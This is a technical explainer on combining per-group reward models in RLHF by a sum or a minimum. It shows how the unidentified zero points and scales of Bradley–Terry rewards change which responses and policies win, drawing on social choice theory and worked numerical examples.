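# Normalizing group-specific reward models before combining them by a sum or a minimum

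## Background: one reward model per annotator group, and two ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators read pairs of responses and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to give any response a numerical score, called its reward, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Usually, one reward model is fitted to all annotators' marks. When groups of annotators want different things, researchers have proposed fitting one reward model per group and training a single language model on a combination of the group scores, most simply their sum or their minimum. These combinations add or compare scores from different groups, so the outcome can depend on normalization, meaning any rule that sets the zero point of each group's scores,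 their unit, or both before they are combined.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard pipeline in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a model already trained to predict text on good examples of the task. The result is the reference policy, π_ref. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule of behaviour; here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Second, the model generates pairs of responses to many prompts, annotators pick the better response in each pair, and developers train a reward model on these choices.

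Getting from picks to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce picks. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(y) is the reward of response y to the prompt, and σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, annotators are equally likely to choose either. A reward gap of 1 means they choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 5 means more than 99%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, by minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. The formula depends only on gaps, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probability of any choice, and the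 choices can't determine that constant.

The third step trains the policy π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and the responses y that the policy generates. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the policy's distribution differs from that of π_ref. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is included because the comparisons cover only a sparse sample of what a language model could write, and a policy far from π_ref generates responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

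For a single prompt, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula with a β that is the inverse of the one used here. Suppose there are two responses, which the reference policy produces equally often, and their rewards differ by 2. The trained policy produces the higher-reward response 88% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.5. So when the penalty is weak, a modest difference in reward makes the policy produce one response almost every time, even if the difference comes from an error in the reward model.

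### What one pooled reward model does to a minority

All of this assumes that annotators share one reward function r. They are then interchangeable, and any disagreement between two of them comes from noise in at least one of their judgments. This is roughly right for arithmetic or spelling. When annotators disagree about values or taste, however, fitting the reward model also decides whose preference prevails, by a rule that nobody chose.

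Chakraborty and colleagues show that with two or more groups and unlimited data, the pooled fit reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators belong to a group that picks y₁ over y₂ 65% of the time, while the other 20 belong to a group that picks y₁ 1% of the time. If everyone labels equally often, the pooled rate of picking y₁ is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.522. The pooled reward model gives y₁ a reward 0.09 higher than y₂. A model fitted to the larger group alone would give it a reward 0.62 higher, so the smaller group's nearly unanimous preference for y₂ narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it.

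With more than two responses, the pooled model acts as a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, in the idealized case where every response can take any reward, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The Borda count, one of many voting rules, tends to favour broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, so pooling does not always rank the majority's favourite first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that when the pooled labels come from an unrepresentative set of contractors, the resulting policy optimizes an implicit aggregation rule and not the preferences of society.

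Chakraborty and colleagues found a large loss for the minority in an experiment with simulated annotators. They had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups, with different instructions about what to prefer, and trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' choices. With equal numbers from each group, the model correctly predicted 67% of one group's test choices and 70% of the other's. At two to one, it was right on 73% for the majority and 49% for the minority, and at ten to one, on 72% and 42%. Both minority figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing. Because the experimenters wrote the disagreement into the instructions, these percentages don't show how badly real minorities fare, but the minority does lose accuracy, as the averaging argument predicts.

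The difficulty remains when the groups are the same size. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with three alternatives. Half the population ranks them A, B, C, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Each half assigns rewards of 1, ½ and 0 to its first, second and third choices. Every pooled comparison is a tie, so a single reward model gives all three alternatives the same reward. Chance then decides whether the policy produces the compromise, B, or an alternative that half the population likes least.

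### Obtaining a reward model for each group

Researchers address this problem by preserving the disagreement between groups until someone has chosen a rule for settling it. A group reward model is a function, learned from one annotator group's comparisons, that scores a response to a prompt. Researchers get such models in two ways.

If the data record who made each comparison, one way to get a reward model for each group is to sort the comparisons by group label and fit a Bradley–Terry model to each set. *Projection Optimization* (2025) mentions gender, political views and marital status as possible labels. Zhong and colleagues use the term "party" for either a single person or a group of stakeholders. Because small groups supply few comparisons, they estimate all the parties' rewards together. Each party's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared features, which are learned from everyone's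 data, and only the weights are specific to the party. Whoever picks the labels also determines which disagreements can show up. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks that anyone who claims pluralism state whose preferences define success.

The other way, for data without group labels, is clustering. Chakraborty and colleagues fix the number of groups in advance and start with one reward model for each. They assign each annotator to the model under which that annotator's recorded choices are most probable, refit each model on its assigned annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle. In a test with 60 simulated annotators, drawn evenly from two groups, the procedure sorted everyone correctly by the fourth round. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study a similar scheme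 and point out that more clusters fit people's tastes more closely but leave each reward model with fewer comparisons to learn from.

In both procedures, annotators in groups A and B say which of two responses they like better. No annotator reports whether A likes a response more than B does.

### Two objectives for one policy

With several reward models in hand, developers could train several policies and give each user the one that fits. If one policy has to serve everybody, they need a rule for combining the rewards. Write r_k for the reward model of group k. The summed objective is to choose π so as to maximize

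Σ_k w_k E[r_k(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the weights w_k might be the groups' shares of the population, or might all be equal. Zhong and colleagues use equal weights and call that a modeling and normative choice. The max-min objective is to choose π so as to maximize

min_k E[r_k(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In moral philosophy and in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, the sum is called the utilitarian rule and the minimum the egalitarian rule. The minimum depends only on the worst-off group, meaning the group with the lowest expected reward under the policy. That group can change as the policy changes, and the training algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues identifies it again at each step. The minimum is taken over each group's average reward, so a policy that favours A on some prompts and B on others, or that mixes responses to the same prompt, can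 give both groups a tolerable expected reward even though each dislikes some of the responses.

Summing group rewards differs from pooling comparisons. For the hundred annotators from before, fitting each group separately gives the group of eighty a reward gap of 0.62 in favour of y₁ and the group of twenty a gap of 4.60 in favour of y₂. The population-weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.42, so y₂ wins. Pooling averages the choice probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1 however lopsided a group's choices become, whereas reward gaps can grow without limit.

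The sum and the minimum give different results in the three-alternative case of Zhong and colleagues. With equal weights and no KL penalty, A, B and C each give the two halves of the population a total of 1, so the sum ranks them equally. If the policy must pick one alternative, the minimum selects B, because B gives each half ½, while A or C would give one half 0. *APPA* (2026), which studies groups that train a shared model without pooling their data, finds that simple averaging tends to favour majorities, while the minimum depends only on the worst-performing group and ignores useful information from the rest. This debate is still mostly among researchers, since developers have not yet applied such methods to broadly available models, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026).

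### Is a 2 from one group worth a 2 from another?

B counts as a fair compromise in that case because it gives each side ½, and the two halves are equal because Zhong and colleagues defined the rewards that way. With learned rewards, if group A's and group B's models both give a response a 2, nothing guarantees that the two scores represent the same amount of anything.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each number a meaning within its own group. Each group's annotators would pick this response 88% of the time over one that their own group's model scores at 0. But the responses scored at 0 may not be the same for both groups, or equally good for them. Equal odds of picking a response also don't establish that the two groups care equally about getting it. Yet both objectives treat the two numbers as the same quantity. The sum lets a point gained by A make up for a point lost by B (at equal weights),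 and the minimum treats the group with the lower average as the worse-off one.

A small example makes it possible to follow what this does to the outcome. There is one prompt, with four possible responses and two groups of annotators, whose reward models have returned these numbers:

| Response | Reward for group A | Reward for group B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| d | −5 | 0.1 |

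Group A ranks the responses a, b, c, d, and group B ranks them c, b, d, a. A's rewards are also farther apart than B's. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A's annotators pick a over b 73% of the time, b over c 95% of the time, and c over d more than 99% of the time. B's annotators pick c over b 62% of the time, b over a 62% of the time, and d over a 52% of the time. The table doesn't show whether B's annotators care less about the answer, care just as much but disagree with each other, or paid less attention when choosing.

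In the example, both groups rank response d below b and c, although B slightly prefers d to a. A method that chooses d therefore violates unanimity, also known as Pareto efficiency, which requires that a collective choice not go against a preference that everyone shares.

The reference policy is uniform, so before preference training the model gives each of the four responses with probability ¼. The sum weights the two groups equally. Unless noted otherwise, the calculations leave out the KL penalty and pick a single response.

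## What comparison data leave open in a group's rewards

Adding 5 to each of group B's rewards in the example changes them from 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.1 to 5, 5.5, 6 and 5.1 for responses a, b, c and d. By the Bradley–Terry formula, B's annotators still pick c over b 62% of the time, because the gap between the two rewards is still 0.5. But under response a, B looked worse off than A before the change (0 against 4) and now looks better off (5 against 4). The choices of B's annotators cannot show which set of rewards is right.

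### An offset for every prompt and every group

The same goes for any number c_k(x) added to all of group k's rewards for prompt x, since the formula depends only on differences between rewards. The number can change from prompt to prompt because annotators only compare two responses to the same prompt. With two groups and a thousand prompts, there are two thousand free constants. There are more if A's annotators compared a with b and c with d but never compared a or b with c or d, because one could then also add the same number to the rewards of c and d without contradicting any choice.

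Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that an annotator's preference for one response over another doesn't reveal whether both are good, both are bad, or one is good and the other poor. A group choosing between two answers it likes can therefore leave the same record as a group choosing between two it finds insulting.

When there is only one reward model, a constant offset in its rewards doesn't affect the trained policy. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every term in the policy's formula by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1. Developers of ordinary RLHF therefore have little reason to control the offset.

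If nobody controls the overall level of a reward model's scores, it depends on the details of training. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer turns an internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. On each pair, the loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down equally hard, so it puts no net pressure on their common level. A constant term in the last layer therefore keeps its initial value unless a penalty on large parameters draws it toward zero. The parts of the representation that encode the prompt add the same amount to both scores, and the comparisons don't correct that amount either. Two training runs can therefore end with the same gaps between scores but different levels.

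Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met this problem when they combined several reward models for the same task into an ensemble. They call the median and the minimum across models "meaningless" if each model has its own constant for a prompt. Their remedy is a small penalty during training,

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one and η a small positive number. It draws the two rewards in each pair toward opposite sides of zero. For models that all estimate the same quantity, any shared convention will do. For models of two different groups, the same penalty would put each group's average reward over the compared responses near zero, and so would treat the groups as equally well off, on average, with those responses. If A finds all of them tolerable and B finds all of them offensive, that is wrong, and the comparisons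 can't reveal the mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxicity annotations, don't have this freedom.

### A constant that cancels from every comparison

Zhong and colleagues deal with the offset by an explicit assumption. In the revised version of their paper, party m's reward for response a to prompt s is

R_m(s, a) = θ_m · φ(s, a) + C₀,

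where φ(s, a) is a list of numerical features, θ_m holds the party's weights on them, and C₀ is a fixed constant, the same for every party and prompt. C₀ cancels from every comparison. They need it because their main objective is Nash welfare, which multiplies the parties' values together and so requires all of them to be positive. They guarantee this by taking C₀ larger than BL, where B is an upper limit on the length of any θ_m and L on the length of any φ. They remark that other choices of C₀ may lead to other welfare-maximizing policies, and that all their guarantees are conditional on the one they fix.

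The example shows this if we leave out response d, whose reward of −5 for A would require a C₀ above 5. Adding C₀ = 1 to both groups' rewards gives products of 5 × 1 = 5 for a, 4 × 1.5 = 6 for b and 1 × 2 = 2 for c, so b wins. Adding C₀ = 5 instead gives 45, 44 and 30, so a wins. The winner changes at C₀ = 3, although changing the constant would not change any annotator's choices.

Assuming a common constant C₀ also presupposes that the zero point of the features means the same thing to every party. Subtracting a vector v(s) from the features of every response to prompt s leaves the differences between responses unchanged, so all comparisons stay the same. But it lowers party m's reward by θ_m · v(s), which is a different amount for each party. Zhong and colleagues suggest taking the features φ from a pretrained language model, but nothing in pretraining gives their zero point a shared meaning.

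### The scale is a ratio of preference to noise

The scale is open in a different way, because the data determine its value but not what that value measures. Doubling B's rewards would make the formula predict that B's annotators pick c over b 73% of the time instead of 62%, and enough data would refute that prediction.

The usual justification of the Bradley–Terry model supposes that an annotator has a utility u(y) for each response, that random noise disturbs each utility at the moment of choice, and that the annotator picks whichever response comes out higher. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this set-up with noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, whose spread is τ. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which gives

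P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((u(y₁) − u(y₂))/τ).

A reward model's formula has no separate noise scale τ, so the model fits r = u/τ, up to the offset. Multiplying a group's utilities and its noise by the same positive s leaves every probability unchanged. A's reward gap of 1 between a and b could therefore come from a utility gap of 1 with noise of 1, or a utility gap of 5 with noise of 5. Large rewards can mean that people care a great deal, or that people with mild preferences apply them very consistently because they know the subject or took their time.

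A common way to model varying noise, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is to give each annotator a rationality parameter, which is larger for people whose choices follow the underlying reward more closely. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes this parameter a function of the annotator's characteristics, interprets it as rationality or expertise, and has to estimate it jointly with the reward. This can work as long as the annotators share one underlying reward function, because any difference in their choice rates must then come from noise. But group reward models exist because the groups value the responses differently. Once each group has its own utilities, the data determine only the product of rationality and utility, and every way of splitting that product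 fits the data equally well.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable for each user from a few of that user's choices and let the reward model depend on it. They argue from the same formula that, because the choices lack information about scale, the learned rewards may differ vastly in scale between users, which can interfere with training a policy on many users' rewards. They therefore bound the rewards.

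### Disagreement inside a group shrinks its rewards

When a group's members disagree, the group's choices are less predictable than those of its members, so the group's reward model gives the compared responses rewards that differ only slightly.

Suppose every member of a group picks y₁ over y₂ with probability 0.95. The fitted gap g then satisfies σ(g) = 0.95, so g = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Now suppose only 80% of the members have this preference and the other 20% prefer y₂ just as strongly, picking y₁ with probability 0.05. The pooled rate of picking y₁ is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and the fitted gap falls to ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.21.

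Some of this reduction is reasonable. The dissenters' gaps point the other way, and the average of all members' gaps is 0.8 × 2.94 − 0.2 × 2.94 = 1.77. The further drop, from 1.77 to 1.21, happens because the fit averages probabilities instead of gaps. It gets worse as people feel more strongly:

| Size of each member's own gap | Fitted gap, unanimous group | Average gap, group split 80/20 | Fitted gap, group split 80/20 |
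|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 2.94 | 2.94 | 1.77 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.00 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.00 | 1.39 |

With 20% dissent, the fitted gap can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however much the members care. A unanimous group has no such ceiling.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, prove a general version for rewards that are weighted sums of features, when the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit is proportional to an average of the individuals' reward functions, with each person weighted by the variance of their choices. Someone who chooses almost at random has a high weight. As a person's choices approach certainty, their weight falls so fast that their contribution goes to zero. Aouad and colleagues describe the people who lose influence this way as those who care most strongly "or have the most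 informed opinion", two explanations that the scale of a person's rewards can't distinguish.

Even when everyone's choices are equally noisy, the amount of noise can determine the pooled ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people and three responses. One type assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. The second response has a higher average reward than the first (5 versus 4.5), but with standard noise, a pooled fit ranks the first higher. With twice the noise and the same rewards, it ranks the second higher.

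Group B in the running example could be a case of shrinkage. Its gap between c and b is 0.5, while A's gap between b and c is 3. But if each member of B had a gap of 3, like the members of A, and 63.5% favoured c while 36.5% favoured b, together they would pick c over b 62% of the time, as in the table. B's members would then care as much as A's do but disagree about which response is better.

So how researchers draw the groups also affects the units. Suppose they use a clustering procedure to find the two camps in the group split 80/20, then fit a reward model to each. Both camps now have a gap of 2.94, where the group as a whole had 1.21, although nobody's preferences have changed.

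### Near-unanimous choices and small samples

The opposite distortion appears when a group's recorded choices all favour y₁. The loss −log σ(g) then keeps falling as g grows, so no finite gap fits best, and the gap the model learns depends on when training stops. Under plain gradient descent on a single gap, g grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it. If developers stop training one group's model early and let another's run longer, the two groups' rewards end up on different scales.

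A small group's comparisons can be unanimous by chance. If people pick y₁ 95% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 of them will all pick it, and practically no chance that 1,000 will. With so little data, developers would normally add a penalty on large rewards, which shrinks small groups' rewards more than large groups'. If the observed rate is exactly 95%, the fitted reward gap g is 2.94 without a penalty. With a penalty of g²/2, it is 2.89 for 1,000 comparisons and 1.81 for 20. A small group's reward scale can therefore come out too large or too small, depending on a training choice unrelated to its preferences.

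Large gaps are hard to measure even without these accidents. When two responses' rewards differ by 5, annotators pick the better one 99.3% of the time, and when they differ by 6, 99.8%. Telling those rates apart with any confidence takes well over a thousand comparisons, whereas about twenty are enough to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1. Similarly, Viano and colleagues note that the error guarantees for all known methods that learn from rankings alone get exponentially worse as the largest possible reward grows. In the example, A's annotators almost never pick d over anything, so its reward of −5 could easily have come out as −4 or −7.

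### What anonymous comparisons can and cannot recover

When members disagree, no estimator can in general recover the average of their gaps without information about who made which choice. Two populations, built on an example of Aouad and colleagues, show why. In the first, 70% of people prefer y₁ by a gap of 1 and 30% prefer y₂ by a gap of 10. The pooled rate of picking y₁ is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005, or about 0.512, but the average gap is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, strongly in favour of y₂. In the second, everybody prefers y₁ by a gap of 0.047, so the average gap favours y₁, and the pooled rate is again about 0.512. If each comparison comes from a new, anonymous annotator, the two populations generate the same data.

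Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from such comparison data, under any continuous model of choice, even with only two responses and two types of people. One of their proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and adds people who are indifferent between all responses until the original population makes up a fraction 1/γ of the total. This leaves the average reward of every response unchanged, but nearly all the choices now come from the indifferent people, so the data approach coin flips as γ grows. The same construction works for any starting ranking, so populations with different rankings can produce nearly the same data, and no method can reliably tell them apart.

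Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming symmetry: for every deviation from the average utility, the opposite deviation is equally common. The pooled rate is then exactly 50% when two responses have the same average utility, and it rises with the difference in averages, so the majority's choice always agrees with the average. Their sign estimator fits a reward function to match majority choices, ignoring the size of the majorities. In a test with simulated personas calibrated to real users, it disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for the standard fit. The 70/30 population violates the symmetry assumption, because its minority has a gap of 10 with no counterpart on the other side. For rewards built from weighted features, the estimator also recovers only the direction of the average weights, which is enough to rank responses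 within one group, but adding that group's rewards to another's requires their length as well.

Shirali and colleagues show that the spread of people's gaps, which standard estimators can't recover from anonymous data, can be estimated when each record holds two choices by the same person. The two groups from the shrinkage calculation show why. In the group split 80/20, a random member picks y₁ on two separate occasions with probability 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.72. In the group where every member picks y₁ with probability 0.77, the probability is 0.77² = 0.59. Repeated choices therefore distinguish two groups that both pick y₁ 77% of the time, provided people aren't just remembering their first answer.

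When someone from every type labels each pair, the pairs on which they all agree are enough to recover the sum of the types' reward gaps, because the odds that all choose y₁ rather than all choose y₂ equal the exponential of that sum. Shirali and colleagues tried this with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, and a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%.

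Researchers who fit one reward model per group know which group each choice came from. Within each group, though, the choices are usually still pooled and anonymous, so the same points about shrinkage apply.

Response times are another possible source of information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models each labeler as gathering noisy evidence about two options until it is strong enough to decide. Evidence builds up faster when the utility gap is large, so quick decisions point to strong preferences, and the average gap can be learned from pooled labels. But these data still determine the gap only relative to noise, now in the evidence rather than the choice. Multiplying a labeler's gap, the noise and the amount of evidence required by the same factor leaves both choices and times unchanged.

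### Does choice noise supply a common unit?

In every group, a reward gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time. That gap could therefore serve as a common unit, which might address the worry about scale.

It would be the right unit if the noise in people's judgments, measured in terms of how much they care, were equally large for everyone, and if disagreement within groups were absent or at least did not shrink one group's rewards more than another's. Every reward would then be a utility divided by the same τ, and a gap of 2 would represent the same difference in utility for A as for B, though the offsets would remain as free as before. Much of the literature proceeds this way. Aouad and colleagues give every user Gumbel noise with a spread of 1, and also assume an option that is worth zero to all users. Shirali and colleagues apply the same choice function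 to all types, and with only the offsets left free, they conclude that weighted sums of the types' rewards are the only well-defined way to combine them.

Equal noise is a claim about people that comparison data can't test, because any difference in noise is indistinguishable from a difference in utilities. Suppose B's annotators worked in a hurry and had four times the noise of A's. Expressing B's utilities in A's unit would then require multiplying B's column by 4, which gives 0, 2, 4 and 0.4, and b would have the largest sum instead of a. The annotators' choices fit this assumption exactly as well as they fit equal noise. Deciding between the two requires other evidence, such as ratings, and a reason to think that people use the rating scale alike.

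The limited evidence suggests that consistency differs, at least among individuals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgments varied within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset, relative to what random answers by the same person would produce. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but the degree of inconsistency varied continuously from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators to remove. This is only an indirect measure of τ, since a person may have good reasons to judge two items under one theme differently. Differences between individuals could also average out between large groups recruited in the same way, but this is much less likely when one group consists of, say, physicians who label at leisure and the other of contractors paid by the item.

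## What a sum and a minimum each presuppose about comparisons between groups

Whether a free zero or a doubtful unit matters depends on how developers combine the rewards, because some rules give the same outcome whatever zeros the groups' rewards have. Economists worked this out for people's utilities in the 1970s. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, pointed out that if a collective ranking has to stay the same when a certain kind of information changes, the planner can't use that information.

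d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, write such restrictions as formulas. They consider a planner who has a utility function for each person and wants a rule that turns every possible set of utility functions into a ranking of the options. If the planner regards some change to the numbers as meaningless, the rule must give the same ranking before and after it. With group reward models, groups take the place of persons, and the options are responses or whole policies.

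### Which changes of zero and unit the two rules tolerate

Suppose each group's rewards have their own zero and unit. Replacing r_k by α_k + β_k r_k, with any positive β_k, then doesn't change what the rewards mean. A planner can still say that A's gain from c to b is three times its gain from b to a, but can't say whether A's gain is larger than B's.

If the groups' rewards share a unit but not a zero, replacing each r_k with α_k + β r_k, with the same positive β for all groups, changes nothing meaningful. It scales every gain and loss by the same factor, so we can say that group A gains more from a change than group B loses. This is unit comparability, and it is enough for the sum, because the new total, Σ α_k + β Σ r_k, ranks the responses as before. It isn't enough for the minimum, because the α_k can change which group has the lowest reward.

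Level comparability means that a planner can say which group is worse off, but not by how much. Applying the same increasing function φ to every group's reward, r_k → φ(r_k), then changes nothing meaningful. The lowest group stays lowest, so the minimum ranks the responses as before. The sum may rank them differently, because φ can widen some gaps between rewards and narrow others.

When all groups' rewards share the same zero and unit, the only changes that leave the rewards' meaning intact are r_k → α + β r_k with the same α and β for every group, and a planner can use either the sum or the minimum.

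| Meaningless changes | Comparisons between groups that make sense | Sum usable? | Minimum usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_k → α_k + β_k r_k | none | no | no |
| r_k → α_k + β r_k | gains and losses | yes | no |
| r_k → φ(r_k) | levels | no | yes |
| r_k → α + β r_k | both | yes | yes |

The four-response example illustrates each failure. In the compression row below, φ leaves rewards up to 1 unchanged and replaces any higher reward t with 1 + (t − 1)/4, so A's rewards for a and b drop from 4 and 3 to 1.75 and 1.5.

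| Change to the rewards | Response with the largest sum | Response with the largest minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | a (4) | b (0.5) |
| Add 5 to B's | a (9) | a (4) |
| Add 5 to B's, then divide B's by 10 | a (4.5) | b (0.55) |
| Multiply B's by 4 | b (5) | b (2) |
| Compress both groups' rewards above 1 | b (2) | b (0.5) |
| Double both groups' and add 1 | a (10) | b (2) |

Multiplying B's original rewards by a positive number never changes which single response has the largest minimum, because b is the only response that gives both groups a positive reward. This result depends on where the zeros happen to lie. If we add 5 to each of B's rewards, dividing the new rewards by 10 changes the choice from a to b.

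A common zero is not enough for the minimum if each group has its own unit. The meaningless changes are then r_k → α + β_k r_k, with the same α for every group. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a rule that must ignore these changes must also ignore separate changes of zero. Suppose we add 1 to the rewards of groups A and B, double B's, and then subtract 1 from both. A's rewards return to their original values, but each of B's changes from r to 2r + 1, so B's zero has moved relative to A's. The common zero is useful only if it is a particular point with its own meaning, such as the same real level of well-being for every group.

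With three or more groups, the sum requires more than a ranking of gains and losses by size. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) discusses a change from which one person gains more than either of two others loses. If the gain is 3 and the losses are 2 and 1.5, the total falls. If the losses are 1 and 0.5, the total rises, though the order of the three amounts is the same. Other options can supply the missing measurement, such as one that gives the second person a gain exactly equal to the third person's loss from this change. Group reward models return numbers directly, but the unit of those numbers comes from choice noise.

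### Without comparisons, one group decides

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, severely limits the rules available to a developer who wants to avoid all comparisons between groups. Arrow asked for a rule that produces a ranking whatever people's preferences are, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). With at least three options, the only rules that meet all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person, named in advance, always prevails. For a language model, this would mean training on one group's reward model and ignoring the others.

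In Arrow's framework, people only rank options, whereas reward models also measure the gaps between them. These gaps don't help if each group's rewards have their own zero and unit. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, credit this result to Sen and explain why it holds. Independence means that the rule can compare two options using only each group's rewards for those two, and changing the zero and unit can turn any two rewards into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying by 107 and subtracting 328 turns group A's rewards for a and b from 4 and 3 into 100 and −7, so the rule can use only the fact that A prefers a to b.

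Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that the impossibility remains when people have consistent preferences over lotteries. This matters here because a policy is a lottery over responses. They would give up part of independence, and they explain why with an example from David Pearce. Four of five children get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that is cured under y and kills the child under x. If a rule uses only preferences between x and y, its choice is based only on the fact that four children prefer x and one prefers y. Preferences over further options, such as one in which one of the first four dies, would show how little the extra toy matters.

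Some normalizations, such as range normalization and z-scoring, set a group's unit from its rewards for a whole set of responses. They violate independence, because the order of a and b can depend on how much A dislikes d, even if the policy never produces d.

Allowing comparisons between people brings back few rules. d'Aspremont and Gevers keep independence and the unanimity condition, and add anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same if people trade places. With a common unit and a freely chosen zero for each person, only the equally weighted sum satisfies these conditions. With level comparability, they add two more conditions. People who are indifferent between all the options must not affect the ranking, and the rule must not always favor the best-off. Only leximin then remains, which ranks by the minimum and breaks ties by the next-lowest person. In the example, a and c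 both have a minimum of 0, and leximin ranks a above c because the other group gets 4 under a and 1 under c.

Even when both zero and unit are common, few more rules become available. For three or more people, Blackorby and Bossert report that similar conditions leave only leximin and rules that agree with the sum whenever two sums differ. Roberts gives a consequence that may be unwelcome. If the planner considers utilities of (8, 14) exactly as good as (10, 10), then (9, 12) and (6, 18) must be exactly as good too, because they halve and double the distances from 10. So the planner can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows.

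### Offsets and scales when training a policy

If each group k's rewards for prompt x rise by an offset c_k(x), the summed objective rises by

Σ_k w_k E[c_k(x)],

where the expectation runs over prompts only. The policy has no influence on the prompts, so the best policy stays the same, as it does with a single reward model.

In the max-min objective, the offsets can change which group is worst off, and so the best policy. With a KL penalty, the best max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted sum of the rewards. For a single prompt it has the form

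π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(Σ_k λ_k r_k(y)/β),

where the weights λ_k are nonnegative and add up to 1. Offsets cancel from this formula, but they help determine the λ_k. Weight shifts toward the group with the lower expected reward until the two are equal, or until one group has all the weight. In the example with β = 1, B gets 99.6% of the weight, and the policy produces c most often, 42% of the time. After adding 5 to B's rewards, A has the lower expected reward whatever the weights, so A gets all the weight. The policy then produces a 72% of the time and c 1% of the time.

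Changing a group's scale can move the optimum of either objective. In the sum, doubling r_k has the same effect as doubling the weight w_k, so a decision to weight all groups equally is incomplete until someone has fixed the units. In the max-min objective, rescaling can change the best mixture of responses even when the best single response stays the same. Without a KL penalty, the best mixture for the example's original rewards is 71% c and 29% b, which gives each group an expected reward of 0.86. Multiplying B's rewards by 4 changes the best mixture to 20% c and 80% b.

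By the classification above, multiplying all groups' rewards by the same s should be harmless to both rules. With a KL penalty it isn't. For the sum,

Σ_k w_k E[s r_k] − β KL = s (Σ_k w_k E[r_k] − (β/s) KL),

and the same factoring works for the minimum. Rescaling everybody's rewards by s is equivalent to dividing the penalty's weight by s. In the example with β = 1, the summed objective leads to a policy that produces a 60% of the time. If both groups' rewards double, the figure rises to 73%. Normalization therefore also determines how far training moves the model from the reference policy, and a comparison of two normalizations at the same β may partly measure a difference in that distance.

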